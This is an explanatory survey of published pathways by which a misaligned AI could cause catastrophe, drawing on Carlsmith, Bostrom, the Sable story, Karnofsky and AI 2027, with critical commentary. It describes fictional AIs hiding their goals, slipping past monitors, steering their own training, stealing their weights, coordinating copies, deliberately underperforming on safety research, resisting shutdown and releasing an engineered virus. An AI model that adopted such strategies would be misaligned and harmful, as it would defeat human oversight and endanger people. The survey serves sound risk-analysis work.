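# How a Misaligned AI Could Cause Human Catastrophe: The Published Pathways

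## From a general worry to a specific pathway

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend. Many researchers think that a sufficiently advanced one could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the collapse of civilisation or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the mid-twentieth century.

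Attempts to explain how the harm would happen are much newer. Each describes a pathway, a chain of causes that leads from an AI's misaligned behaviour to a catastrophe.

### The general argument

The usual argument is that people are building AI systems that make plans and act on them, and nobody can yet guarantee that such a system has the objectives its makers intended. Staying switched on and gaining money, computing power and influence over people will help with nearly any objective. These are called instrumental goals because a system would seek them to achieve something else. A capable enough system might pursue them at humanity's expense, and might succeed.

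The worry rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have a very stupid goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals lead to the same sub-goals. In the standard illustration, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears humans no malice, but removes them because they might switch it off and their bodies contain usable atoms. In an older version, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine that also bears no malice takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement in number theory.

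The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith drew out what makes this different from an ordinary industrial accident. As Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts it, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would be trying. (Carlsmith is more careful than most about the popular analogy with other species, in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Chimpanzees are a good deal smarter than mice, and the fate of the mice was never in their hands.)

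In the paperclip story, the machine "removes the humans", but the story leaves out how it does so, who gave it access to anything that could kill people, and how everyone else responded. The general argument gives a plausible reason why a system might try to take power, then assumes it is capable of doing so. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) makes the same complaint about the field at large, arguing that writers mostly describe these risks in vague terms, reasoning from first principles, and rarely set out step by step how today's systems could turn into a catastrophic threat.

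### What a full pathway has to contain

Safety researchers call a worked-out account of this kind a threat model. The index page *Threat Models (AI)* on the forum LessWrong uses the term in its simplest sense, for a story of how a particular risk plays out. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposes a more demanding definition, in which a threat model combines a development model (how people come to build powerful AI) with a risk model (how that AI then leads to catastrophe).

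Shah's examples show why both halves matter. One is the old picture of AI as a utility maximiser, a system that always picks the action scoring highest on some fixed measure of value. The danger is clear enough, since such a system would seek power, survival and resources, and there are obvious remedies to try, such as building systems that maximise less hard. But the picture doesn't explain how anyone would build a utility maximiser, so there is no way to tell how likely that is. Someone who starts from language models, which learn by predicting text, has the opposite problem. They have a believable route to powerful AI but no account of what goes wrong, so they don't know what to fix. Shah adds that both halves must concern the same AI. This is easy to get wrong, because a story can begin with a trained neural network and end with an ideal maximiser without anyone noticing the change.

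Shah's own candidate pathway starts with neural networks that acquire general skills from training on many different tasks. When something changes in the world, such as a pandemic, the system adapts competently and continues to have large effects, but no longer the ones people want. Shah offered this as a sketch and said the field did not yet have compelling examples of either half.

Chin's method comes from safety engineering. For each risk, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then maps the causal steps between them. With biological or chemical weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass casualties. Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because in cybersecurity it implies an attacker, and some AI risks don't involve one.

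Three boxes are a good start. For a misaligned AI they are too few, since the system may have to get past people at several different points. A pathway that an outsider could check needs at least these links:

1. Motive: why the system acts against people's wishes. It may have an unintended objective that power would serve, or it may simply be pushing up a badly chosen measure that its training rewarded.
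2. Opportunity: the permissions that people give it, meaning systems, data, money and authority. Carlsmith expects people to hand these over even to doubtful systems, because the systems are useful and competitors will use them anyway.
3. Capability: what the system must be able to do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, names the skills at which AI would have to get much better: working alone towards distant goals, concealing what it does, slipping past the people who monitor it, getting into systems that matter outside the computer, and keeping itself running when people try to switch it off.
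4. Means of harm: what actually kills people or takes power from them, whether a weapon, an attack on infrastructure or control of the institutions people depend on.
5. Failed response: why nobody stops it, including people who have other AI systems on their side.
6. Irreversibility: why society cannot recover afterwards. One of Carlsmith's examples is a system with so many backup copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet.

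Vague accounts of AI catastrophe tend to be vaguest about why the human response would fail. Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect it to. First, a misaligned system with long-term objectives may behave well long after release, because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk of detection. Second, safety can require spending more money or accepting worse performance. If a cautious company does this and a reckless one doesn't, the cautious company falls behind, along with any well-behaved AI it hoped to use in defence.

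Even the motive is in dispute, at least for existing systems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that current models show only "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point, or break a common-sense constraint to finish the task. These failures are still related to the task, and the model is not covertly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. If he is right, developers can use one AI to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude, and the failed response becomes harder to explain. Barak does not rule out that covert scheming will emerge as capabilities grow, and he thinks bounded misalignment could itself do extreme harm where the stakes are high, for instance when AI systems help to build their successors.

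### Kinds of pathway

Kasirzadeh draws the broadest distinction, between decisive and accumulative pathways. In a decisive pathway, an abrupt, large-scale event causes catastrophe, such as an AI takeover in which AI systems gain enough power that humans can no longer overrule them. Most of the older literature assumes this kind of pathway. In an accumulative pathway, smaller harms or losses build up and weaken society's resilience until it collapses under a shock that a healthier society would have survived. This pathway can involve much weaker AI systems than the decisive one requires, but anyone proposing it has to explain why people would tolerate one damaging change after another without correcting course.

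Loss of control, the condition in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop AI systems, can also be active or passive. It is active if the AI resists them, and passive if they have handed over decisions and can't practically take them back, as when a government no longer employs anyone who could do the work. Chin instead divides loss of control by speed, into sudden and gradual. Active loss is often sudden and passive loss is often gradual, but an AI could also resist its overseers quietly for years.

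Misuse, unlike misalignment, is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI that does what they ask. Many researchers consider it the more realistic danger. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), they worry less about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. The distinction is clear in principle, since it depends on whose objective drives the harm. It is harder to apply to specific scenarios, because a misaligned system might get people to do its work, and a human attack might create confusion that gives a misaligned system an opportunity to act.

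Researchers often sort takeover scenarios by whether capabilities jump suddenly or grow step by step, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what the misaligned goals are. At one extreme, a single system leaps to superintelligence in a world otherwise much like today's. At another, many systems spread through the economy over years, each competently pursuing a target that is not quite what people wanted.

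Barak asks more broadly how the whole transition to advanced AI could go badly, and describes five overlapping families of scenarios: catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power in a few human hands, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser troubles combine with no single cause. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would be a hot mess, like the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. Distinguishing the scenarios is useful in practice because a measure against one may contribute to another. For example, restricting access to powerful models may help against misuse but may also concentrate power in the few people who control them.

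### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith's report remains the clearest attempt to break the general argument into a series of premises and assign each a probability. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or strategy; that make and carry out plans; and whose plans accurately account for what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

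In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave their own figures for the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents their figures alongside the originals.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Superforecasters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
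| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
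| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Other writers often quote the resulting figure of about 5%, but Carlsmith was unsure of it. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised it to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in November 2025 about taking a job at the AI company, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the future of the human species, this time without a date or a chain of premises.

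The comparison with the superforecasters is more interesting than either total. On the first three premises they were *more* pessimistic than Carlsmith: they thought it likelier that people would be able to build these systems, would want to, and would find the safe ones much harder to make. The split comes afterwards. Given a world in which all that is true, Carlsmith's figures imply a 26% chance that humanity ends up disempowered (65% of 40%). The superforecasters' figures imply about 1.25%, some twenty times less. In other words, the two sides roughly agreed that a dangerous machine might exist and disagreed about what would happen next, which is the part that a pathway is supposed to fill in. (They also differed over whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics.)

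### What detail buys, and what it costs

Adding a step to a story can never make the whole story more likely. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. But extra steps make a story easier to test. "Something goes terribly wrong with AI" is hard to refute and nearly useless to anyone who wants to prevent it. If the story is that a system copies itself out of a company's data centre, people can check whether systems can do that and whether the company would notice. Evidence against that step makes the story less plausible, but it weakens the broader worry only to the extent that other routes to catastrophe depend on the same step.

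Carlsmith lists several ways that multiplying the premises' probabilities can distort the result. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat linked events as independent. They also avoid very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more premises lowers the total, a problem that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. For that reason, Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound.

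The superforecasters' own answers contain a hint of the problem. Multiplying their figures gives about 0.2%, but their overall estimate for the same outcome was 1%, five times higher. (Some of that gap could be an artefact of how medians combine.)

A deeper objection is to the use of a chain at all. The researcher Nate Soares has argued that the risk is more naturally seen as disjunctive, meaning that there are many ways to fail and survival requires many things to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that the report it reviews may bias readers towards low probabilities by asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, instead of how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Counting separate routes to disaster can raise the estimate, since ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of at least one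 disaster.

Carlsmith replied that combining steps also has a drawback, since it hides how many things must all be true, and that some outcomes really do have many preconditions. A three-premise version of the argument also came out at about 5%, but this is weak confirmation because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent. Carlsmith was also uneasy more generally that the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future like this are usually wrong.

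Nobody has found a way around this, and expert estimates shift widely on little public evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. The chain of estimates is still useful, mostly because it shows where two people disagree, but its final figure of 5% deserves much less attention than it gets.

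### The dispute of September 2026

This argument spread from specialists to the public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as personally estimating a more than 10% chance of this within a decade and admitting that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

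Coxon's case was narrower than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. Coxon's post did not explain how an AI would kill anyone. Coxon soon acknowledged this, writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that this was something to work on.

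Critics made two different points, which much of the coverage conflated. In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the journalist Emily Forlini (2026) wanted evidence of misconduct. Forlini objected that Coxon had named no dangerous project, produced no emails and proposed no law, and quoted another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, who found the whole thing "broad ideas-based". That is a fair complaint about a whistleblower, but even a full set of leaked emails would show only that a company had been careless. It would not explain how carelessness turns into mass death.

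Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, criticized the scenarios themselves. "I think they're sci-fi," Guerrero-Saade told the Associated Press, adding that the leading AI companies are tempted by such arguments because they help with recruitment. The suspicion of self-interest is common, but it fits some speakers better than others. It fits Coxon poorly, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested. Nor was this simply a disagreement between insiders and outsiders, since Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council.

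But calling a scenario "sci-fi" does not identify which step in it fails. Hubinger's 10% figure has a similar problem, because it shows how worried an expert is without giving a step to examine. LessWrong's index lists dozens of posts on such scenarios, going back to March 2019. Their writers disagree about almost everything that Coxon found hard to convey, including whether the AI needs to attack anyone.

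## A superintelligence that overpowers humanity

In the classic pathway, a misaligned AI attacks humanity and wins because it is far more intelligent than anyone trying to stop it. The standard version comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's stages

In Bostrom's scenario, programmers improve an AI until it can do most of the work of improving itself. Three stages follow, which Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) summarises:

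1. Recursive self-improvement. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, so its abilities climb faster and faster (an "intelligence explosion") until it is strongly superintelligent.
2. Covert preparation. The AI works out a robust plan for reaching its long-term goals. It may hide its intentions from the programmers, who could still shut it down.
3. Overt implementation. Once nobody can stop it, the AI has no reason to hide and pursues its goals openly.

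Bostrom lists several "cognitive superpowers", which the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky recaps in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. An AI with these powers could do its own AI research, break into software across the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, out-plan any human opponent and develop cheap weapons that beat existing armies. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

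Whether one system could get that far ahead depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a week, a rival project three months behind has no comparable system to oppose it with. If the same progress takes twenty years, rivals can copy or steal the leader's ideas, and several systems probably reach superintelligence at about the same time.

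Bostrom thought people could infer, "without knowing anything about the detailed means" a superintelligence would use, that it would turn the Earth's resources to its own ends. The inference applies only if the AI has no intellectual peers and nobody has arranged effective safety measures in advance. Most objections to this pathway are doubts about one of these conditions.

Later writers describe the hidden stage in almost the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, expects that a superintelligence would give no cause for concern until it was confident of winning with a first strike (*What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*). IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes a longer wait, until people depend on the AI for nearly everything and can barely resist.

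### Sable

The best-known recent version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI from a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more chips it runs on. According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 specialised chips called GPUs.

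AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's calculation that Sable gets through more than a trillion units of thought during the sixteen-hour test. A person thinking one word for each unit would need about fourteen thousand years.

Sable doesn't hate anyone, but its training has reinforced habits of seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently. During the night it works out that it could accomplish more outside Galvanic's control. Galvanic has alarms for such thinking, but none goes off because Sable's concepts have drifted too far from the ones the alarms detect. The book compares this to an alarm for thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts, which misses someone thinking about electricity. Sable can't simply leave, so it shapes its answers so that the next round of training will strengthen its plans in every later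 copy. It proves a few modest theorems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would attract attention.

Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs obtained through theft, fraud, blackmail or diverted capacity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer alternatives like this at several points so that the plot doesn't depend on any one method. Sable also replaces Galvanic's planned consumer model with one of its own design, which gives it access to the general public. Over the next two months, the copies earn money as remote freelancers, run scams, befriend lonely people and recruit human go-betweens.

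Sable sees other AIs as the main threat to it. It sabotages rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories, because their networks have no outside connection. Sable also has an alignment problem of its own. Further training might change its goals, so it can't make itself superintelligent yet.

In the story, Sable gets an engineered virus released, but it still needs enough people alive to run the power stations and factories it depends on. The virus causes what looks like a mild cold and, about a month later, cancer. Doctors need AI to design a treatment for each patient, so people hand over every GPU in the world to Sable's consumer version. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and resistance to automation disappears because there aren't enough workers left. The cancers then return, and robots replace the people who have died.

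Three years after the test run, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing what it wants, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. In about a week it develops the first of a series of molecular factories, which soon copy themselves and cover the planet with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the survivors on purpose, but it might not need to do so to cause extinction, since its waste heat boils the oceans and its solar collectors destroy the crops.

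Sable has largely won by the time it becomes superintelligent, whereas Bostrom's AI becomes superintelligent before it takes over. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, explains in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares chose Sable's order to show that the danger doesn't depend on early self-improvement. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they describe the plot as "especially slow and comprehensible" and call a direct leap to superintelligence entirely plausible.

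### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence. Even if the first advanced system were only as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, whoever trained it could use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies. This is because training a system takes far more computation than running it.

In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ basic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies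 on the hardware they had, until there were billions. By 2023, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, Karnofsky was considering tens or hundreds of billions of copies.

Both inputs are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the assumption that such AI arrives around 2036. If training takes a hundredth as much computation and running costs stay the same, the starting population drops to 3 million. Newer estimates have fewer copies, but each one works faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), puts the number at millions by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at that speed would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, so the two estimates are closer than they look. (Amodei adds that slow responses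 from the physical world may hold the copies back.)

Because people could still switch off the data centres, Karnofsky argues that the AIs would first need a "headquarters" safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent or buy the property for them, or the AIs might use a company's own servers while pretending to work normally. Until they had a headquarters, most of the AIs would behave well, much as people planning a revolution mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

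The weak point is the assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky asks readers to accept, for the sake of argument, that "for some weird reason" the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. This sets aside the natural objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs to fight back with. The assumption is at least believable for 300 million copies of one model, but someone has to explain why models trained in different ways by rival companies would side with each other against the people they work for.

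Karnofsky's later story, Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, supplies part of an explanation. Companies penalise their AIs for every theft or lie that they discover, and so train them to avoid discovery. Reported incidents fall, the companies take this as proof of safety, and the AIs wait for a chance to act together. This is a decent account of why any one AI would wait. It is less clear how each would know that the others were waiting too. (Karnofsky suggests that they could email each other, but people can read email.)

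### The chess engine

In *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. They compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human opponent can't predict its moves, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", as SuperSummary quotes them.

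The chess analogy works against the common objection that an AI can't win because nobody can describe exactly how it would. People can't describe exactly how the chess engine Stockfish will beat them, but they still lose to it. Blocking one line of attack doesn't help much either, since a much stronger player will usually find another.

But people are sure about Stockfish because they have seen it play a huge number of games, nearly all from equal starting positions. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried unequal ones. By the standard rating formula, titotal, a casual player, should beat Stockfish about once in 1.3 million games. The odds changed completely when Stockfish started with pieces missing:

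| Stockfish starts without | Share of games titotal won |
|---|---|
| A queen | about 90% |
| Two bishops | about 50% |
| A rook | about 2% |
| A knight | none |

The samples are small (ten games for the queen, four for the bishops), but the pattern is clear. With a large enough material advantage, a mediocre player beats a far stronger one, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces. The weaker player must still know enough to use the advantage, since titotal, as a child, often lost to a father who played without a queen.

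Nobody knows which advantages in a conflict with an AI would matter as much as an extra queen does in chess. People start with nearly all the armies, factories and electricity, and titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to use its intelligence to stop a missile already heading for its server farm. But the real world also has secrets, betrayal and new technology, which chess lacks and which favour the cleverer side. A commenter on the post objected that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it had guaranteed its victory. Sable follows this strategy, and has taken away most of people's advantages by the time they could notice the conflict.

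Chess also has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board, so an engine can work through millions of positions without moving a piece. There is no comparable set of known rules for a living cell, so an AI trying to build the biotechnology in these stories would need some experiments to find out what works.

### The missing experiments

Critics of this pathway have long complained that its decisive steps rely on technology that nobody can specify. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a book review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) describes the book's reply that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, get as much as possible out of existing data, over-engineer its designs to allow for uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that all this could speed up research enormously, but doubts that it would make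 microscopic self-copying factories easy to build, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, reports in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the biologists Collier asked were all extremely sceptical that such bioengineering could work without many rounds of slow physical experiments. An informal survey doesn't settle the matter, and Collier allows that the biologists may be wrong. The authors defend their ending as their best guess about what is physically possible, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the laws of physics may permit a machine that nobody, however clever, could design in a week.

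How much this damages the story depends on which technology fails. Without the molecular factories, Sable would still have killed a large share of humanity and put robots in their place. The plot would stall much earlier without the virus, because Sable would have no crisis that forces people to hand over the world's computers. That virus has to spread as intended, cause the right diseases after the right delay, and leave enough people alive to keep the electricity on. The story's slow pace makes it easier to believe in other respects, but it also means that an AI that is not yet superintelligent designs the virus. The most demanding engineering in the story therefore comes before the intelligence explosion that might have explained it.

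### Does the story need a leap?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on a competing scenario called AI 2027, objects to the technique earlier in the plot that makes Sable smarter on more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls it a "deus ex machina". Most researchers who worry about AI expect many systems to improve gradually over years, but in this story the technique makes a single AI dangerous overnight. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should defend that view, since it is their main disagreement with everyone else.

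Collier made a similar complaint in *More Was Possible*, noting that the book covers the idea of a very rapid rise to superintelligence in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky answered that the argument doesn't depend on such a rise. After Harms made the same case at length, Collier conceded that "intelligence explosion" had been the wrong term, but maintained that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems.

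Another commenter pointed out that, in the book, companies had caught models thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024, so Sable's thoughts are not new. Someone else replied that the same change in Sable's thinking still makes it more capable and lets it slip past its monitors, and that a more gradual story might not have included this. The reply is more convincing because, although Sable's motives have precedents, the story depends on a jump in ability coinciding with a failure of oversight.

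80,000 Hours' video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* is based on the book but tries to avoid its inventions. In the video, Sable thinks in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. 80,000 Hours concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. This makes the AI more believable, but because it thinks in words, its overseers also have more of its reasoning to read.

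A sharp leap also matters because it would give one system the commanding lead that Bostrom's scenario requires. The philosopher William MacAskill expects a milder version. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. At that pace, a company three months behind the leader would be about a year behind in today's terms. That is a serious disadvantage, but hardly one that leaves the leader without peers. (MacAskill gives a much larger explosion a 10–20% chance, and puts the overall risk of takeover somewhere between 1% and 40%.)

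In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expect AI systems to pass through a middle ground where people can see problems and fix them. They compare this stage to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but nowhere near powerful enough to take over the world. The example is a good one, though they run an AI company and so have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that some system will still be the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, and that whatever keeps it safe must work the first time. Harms compares this to deflecting an asteroid, where long experience with rockets helps but everyone dies if the one attempt fails.

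AI progress can be gradual and still reach a threshold past which an AI could take over. Gradual progress gives people practice with systems just short of that threshold, but the two sides disagree about how much of that practice carries over to systems beyond it. Harms raises the awkward possibility that an AI too weak to take over has little reason to consider trying, so the first one to scheme seriously may also be the first that could succeed.

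Yudkowsky and Soares's final defence of the Sable story is that its plot is replaceable. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on their website, offers other openings, including one with no breakthrough, in which AI slowly spreads through the economy until the AIs could cut humanity out if they coordinated. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the book's earlier arguments support their conclusion and the story only illustrates it. That is reasonable, but if a critic can't weaken the conclusion by finding a flaw in Sable's plan, readers shouldn't become more confident in the conclusion because the plan is vivid. Barnett and colleagues go further and call the whole theory untestable.

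### The people in the way

Kraus noticed that the story requires its human characters to be remarkably passive. Galvanic does no real safety testing of an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's break-ins and blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus found this implausible even for 2025, and more so for a world already disrupted by the AIs leading up to Sable. People could have done better at each obstacle that Sable gets past, for instance by guarding the weights more carefully or stopping the test when the AI began to think in a way that nobody could interpret.

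Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the book by imagining that Galvanic notices the danger and stops, but another company with weaker safeguards charges ahead. They also imagine a government that chooses caution, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless people run it. This reply is stronger than the one about chess because it requires only that competitors don't trust each other, with no assumptions about what a superintelligence could invent. But it also makes the ending depend on what those competitors decide, which was Collier's objection to the book's certainty. Collier argued that no level of intelligence guarantees control of the world, because success also depends on how the other side responds.

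## AI 2027: a takeover that begins in an AI company

Nobody in the Sable story understands what is happening until it is too late. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a story in which people find good evidence of the danger, argue about it in a committee and vote to carry on. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a top-ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI. (Scott Alexander, the blogger who objected to Sable's sudden leap, rewrote the text to make it livelier.)

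The team published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises (in which participants act out a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people. It describes events month by month and gives numbers so that readers could later check it against what happened. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, though they knew any particular detail might be unlikely.

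### Each model builds the next

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It focuses on AIs that are good at AI research, because they help it build better AIs sooner. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At 3x, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Newest model | Research speed-up | What the model can do |
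|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x | Codes quickly but does badly at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x | Nearly matches the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x | Codes better than any human |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x | Does most of the company's research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | Does AI research better than any human |

The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train and run models. The team attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up in the same way. So a 10x multiplier makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

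Agent-1 helps prepare the data that OpenBrain uses to train Agent-2. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then make two discoveries that lead to Agent-3. The first is a training loop in which a model thinks about a problem for a long time, a new model learns to reach its best answers quickly, and the cycle repeats. The second lets the model reason in numbers instead of English, as Sable does. This is more efficient, but people can't read the reasoning.

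The scenario allows for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the world's best coders working at 30 times human speed, but they only quadruple the pace of research because experiments still take time and chips. The team also says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario describes.

### How the goals drift

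OpenBrain trains its models to follow the Spec, a document that describes how they should behave, but it spends far more effort training them to succeed at difficult tasks. It also can't penalise lies it doesn't recognise. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though it flatters people. Agent-3 has learned to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is usually also what is good.

In AI 2027, training encourages the model to gather information and resources because they help with almost any task. At first the model gathers them in order to be a helpful assistant. But working through that justification every time uses computation, so training gradually removes it. The model then pursues information and resources for their own sake, as final goals rather than instrumental ones.

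By September, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. A single copy has no drive to preserve itself, since copies are switched off all the time. But the hundreds of thousands of copies working together try to preserve the group, much as a company tries to stay in business even as its employees come and go.

Unlike Sable, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. It has no reason to, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of the Spec, and it deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose this.

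### The warning signs and the race

OpenBrain still finds evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research. Noise should make it worse, so the most likely explanation is that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing the work badly and the noise disrupts this. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes have raised false alarms before, and no single piece of evidence is conclusive.

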